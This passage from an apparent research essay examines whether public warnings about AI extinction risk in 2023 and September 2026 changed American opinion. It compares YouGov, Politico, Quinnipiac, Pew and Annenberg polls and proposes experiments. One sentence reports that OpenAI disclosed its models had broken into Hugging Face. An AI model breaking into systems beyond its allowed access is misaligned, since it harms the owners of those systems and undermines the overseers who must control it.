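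Researchers could randomly assign people to hear the strongest argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, the strongest argument that it won't, or an argument about something else. They should ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is, in the same format each time, immediately afterward and again after ten days, a month and six months. The later surveys should cover several subjects to hide the study's purpose.

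Halfway through the month, some participants should read a good reply to the argument they heard, as some people in the climate experiment did. A change of mind that ends when someone hears the other side would not last long in public debate. If the researchers use a chatbot, they should also test a text written by a person, since a warning about AI may seem more credible or more absurd when it comes from an AI.

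Researchers could test whether lasting changes of mind are related to good reasoning by planting an error in some copies of the argument. If the effect of the sound version lasted while that of the flawed version faded, people's beliefs a month later would be a better sign of good judgement than their answers on the day. If both effects lasted equally well, persistence would show only that people had been persuaded.

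The first survey could also ask for short-run forecasts about AI, which the researchers could score by the time of the last one.

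## The public warnings of 2023 and 2026 and the polls that followed

Warnings about AI filled the news in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, and polls give some idea of how the whole country responded. Events like these can serve as natural experiments, in which researchers don't control who is exposed to the thing they are studying. Natural experiments work well only if somebody asked the same question before and after the event, and if some similar people missed it. There is no obvious group of people who missed the national news, and the available polls on extinction mostly begin after the warnings did.

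### The letter and the statement of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

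In early April, between the two, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. We can learn little from this about the effect of the letter, because YouGov has no earlier figure to compare it with.

Just before asking about extinction, YouGov had also told the poll's participants about the letter and its fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics pointed this out, so YouGov ran another poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time it asked about extinction before mentioning a pause, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI beside eight other possible causes. The result was again 46%. Either the one-sentence reminder of the letter made little difference, as the small effects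 in the AI Impacts poll would suggest, or the other changes cancelled out its effect.

The figures for other causes help in interpreting the 46% who were concerned about AI ending the human race. About two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, 52% about climate change, and 25% about an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about AI alone. This is inconsistent, since anyone worried that AI will end the human race should be worried that something will. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave the same kind of inconsistent answers.

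YouGov also ran a small randomised experiment on the letter. It asked a third of the participants whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57% did. Another third first read about the letter and the fears expressed in it, and 61% of them supported a pause. The rest also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks, and 60% supported it. With about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. The larger poll, using the same words about the letter only days earlier, had found 69% support. The eight-point drop to 61% doesn't necessarily mean the letter's influence was wearing off, because YouGov had also changed the order of the questions and who could take part.

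### Whether concern faded

YouGov has repeated its question about extinction several times since.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 (both polls) | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the late-2024 figure, which comes from 1,110 adults. The June 2025 figure comes from 1,112 adult citizens. With samples of this size, a ten-point fall is too large to be chance. It looks like the way researchers see opinion changes fade after people read an op-ed or argue with a chatbot.

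Nobody can calculate how much of the letter's effect lasted, because nobody knows how many Americans were concerned before it. If 30% were, the letter raised concern by 16 points, to 46%, and 6 of those points remained in late 2024. If 36% were, the whole effect had disappeared by then. If 46% were, the letter had no effect, and the later fall needs another explanation.

The six-point rise in concern between March and June 2025 is a further difficulty, because it came without any warning as prominent as those of 2023. If both polls had the four-point margin of error that YouGov (2025) gives for the June survey, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. An effect that has faded doesn't come back on its own, so other things must also affect concern, perhaps news about AI or people's own experience with it.

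Growing pessimism about AI in general may explain the rise in concern about extinction, but the timing fits only partly. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, while concern about extinction went from 36% to 37%. Both then rose together, with negative views reaching 47% in June. Negative views have been flat since, at 46% in a survey that YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April 2026.

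The two attitudes also differ in who holds them. In June 2025, weekly users of AI were much more hopeful about it than other people, and 51% of them expected it to have a positive effect on society. Yet in April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age probably explains some of this gap, since people under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned (60% versus 30%) and were also more worried about extinction in general.

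YouGov's March 2026 survey on technology asked about "a technology" rather than AI, which makes the series harder to extend. It found that 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as one for AI alone. But people who see no mention of AI may not think of it, so we can't tell from the 41% whether concern about AI had changed since June 2025.

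### The warnings of September 2026

In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel reported for NPR on 15 September 2026 that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump played the danger down. The warnings came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incident.

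These warnings may also have been better evidence than those of 2023. In 2023, Altman and Amodei signed the statement about extinction but not the letter asking for a pause. A company head seems to give up more by asking his own industry to slow down than by only saying that the technology is dangerous, so he is less likely to do it insincerely.

In a poll for Politico, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought they say it to make their products look powerful, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Like Ben in the earlier example, those 26% take the warnings for advertising, so they have little reason to become more worried.

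For this poll, Public First asked 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September how great they thought the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |

In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. If the 17% meant "almost certain" literally, one American in six was more pessimistic than nearly all AI researchers. Many of them probably chose the strongest available answer to express worry, much as people in Karger's follow-up study chose the lowest number left on the list.

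A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

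The gap between this 73% and YouGov's 46% from 2023 doesn't show that concern rose by 27 points, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival and be somewhat concerned about it.

The 73% also doesn't show that people had accepted the warnings about losing control of AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The question about survival mentions neither, so many people who said yes to it may have been thinking of terrorists or governments.

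Wording affects support for a pause just as much. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% preferred to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In 2023, YouGov found roughly 60% support for a six-month pause, but it asked people to support or oppose that one proposal, while Politico had them choose between two positions and set no time limit.

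### Fear for survival and views of daily life

Quinnipiac also asked, before and after the warnings of 2026, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after weeks of warnings about extinction, the figure was little changed at 53%. The earlier 11-point rise happened during a year without a comparable wave of warnings.

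This could mean that the warnings changed what people believe about survival but not their view of everyday life. Or the warnings may have changed very little, and about 73% would have said they were concerned about survival in March too. Quinnipiac reports no earlier figure for the survival question, so we can't tell from its polls which explanation is right.

The "Doomsday" packet, by contrast, clearly worsened readers' view of AI's effect on society. But those readers answered minutes after finishing it, and a catastrophe is more relevant to a question about society as a whole than to one about daily life.

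Other polls do suggest that worry rose in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings. The experiments would lead us to expect a rise in the week of the warnings, but it is harder to say how much of it remained a month or two later.

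As of early December, no pollster appears to have published a repeat of any of September's questions about extinction. Other polls from the autumn are poor substitutes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll, but people can hold it because they worry about jobs or schools. On 5 November, YouGov again asked about AI's effect on society (YouGov, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026), but its polls in the winter of 2024–25 had shown that answers to this question can change while concern about extinction does not.

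*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys in November, all of which found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Pew interviewed people in June, so its results predate the September warnings. A year earlier, 50% had been more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). Many people choose a middle answer when a question offers one, and Roser points out that this lowers the share who report a positive view.

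### What separate samples cannot show

Nearly all of these polls question a new sample each time, so they can measure how much overall opinion changed but not which people changed their minds. Suppose that 430 people in a sample of 1,000 are concerned about extinction, and that 460 are in a later sample of the same size. The polls would give these results if 30 people in every thousand became concerned and nobody else changed, but also if 230 became concerned and 200 stopped, in which case nearly half the country would have changed its mind.

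A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can tell these cases apart. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March 2026, and questioned 1,241 of them (93%) again in June and July. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares each person's answers from the two rounds.

| View | Average change within the same people | 95% confidence interval |
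|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | +12.5 points | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +3.4 points | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | −1.4 points | −5.1 to +2.3 |

A confidence interval is the range of changes that fits the data reasonably well. For data centres, comparing the two full samples as if they were unrelated gives a range about a third wider than the panel's, so two ordinary polls would each need nearly twice as many respondents to match the panel's precision.

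The panel also shows that many people changed their answers, some of them substantially, while the average hardly moved. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's expectations about AI's impact on the country in the spring and in the summer. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the spring answers did not help predict the summer ones. If answers varied about equally in both surveys, 0.64 implies that individual changes had a standard deviation about 0.85 times that of the answers themselves.

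Some of those people will have answered carelessly on one occasion rather than changed their minds, like the slider users in the AI Impacts poll who could not choose the same position twice. Interviewing the panel a third time would help distinguish careless answers from changed opinions. The spring answers should predict the third set as well as they predicted the second if people's opinions are fixed and their answers merely noisy, and less well if their opinions are drifting.

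The Annenberg survey has the right design for studying public opinion about AI catastrophe, but it did not ask about extinction. It also finished too early, on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and well before the September warnings.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

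Worry rose by 19 points among liberals and did not change among conservatives. This is not backfire, which would have made conservatives less worried, but it also differs from the parallel movement that Coppock found in most of his experiments. The comparison spans more than three years, so it can't show how much of the liberals' rise came from the September warnings.

Surveys between the 2023 and 2026 warnings show the partisan gap opening, though each used a different question. In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Its analysis, reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), calls this a notable shift because Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. The table gives the gaps in later polls.

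| Poll and question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2026: concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| Politico, September 2026: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Politico, September 2026: development should pause | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
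| YouGov, September 2026: concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| The Economist/YouGov, September 2026: AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The gap between the parties is widest when the question asks about the strongest reaction. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the parties differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they see a danger. Comparing ideological labels with party membership and past votes adds confusion, since some Democrats call themselves moderate or conservative.

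The liberal figure could also have risen without anyone becoming more worried, if some worried moderates began calling themselves liberal between 2023 and 2026. This is unlikely to explain the whole 19-point rise, but only a panel survey, which follows the same people over time, could rule it out.

Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have helped divide the parties, given the evidence on cues from party leaders, but the polls can't test this. In Annenberg's figures, the parties didn't move further apart on every question. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. In the summer, similar shares of Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) expected AI to be bad for the country.

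### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

Worry about extinction can be widespread and still have little influence on politics. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

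If 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but didn't rank AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank it. That is about 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end the human race seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority.

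Jain's headline goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. Someone whose top two concerns are prices and health care might put AI third. Voters may also expect extinction to be too far off to rank above immediate concerns such as rent. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 51% thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so for the next ten years.

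Others may think that voting can't do anything about it. During the 1980s, most Americans expected not to survive a nuclear war, but few did anything to prevent one. Some of the 27% may also not have meant "likely" as a forecaster would. Expecting extinction had almost no link to ranking AI highly, which is a reason to doubt that all of them did.

If *The Day After* is any guide, a wave of warnings may remind people of a danger more than it changes their beliefs about it. Asking voters The Argument's two questions again would show whether September 2026 followed the same pattern. If the share ranking AI in their top two had jumped from 6% while the share expecting extinction stayed near 27%, the warnings would mostly have reminded people of something they already believed.
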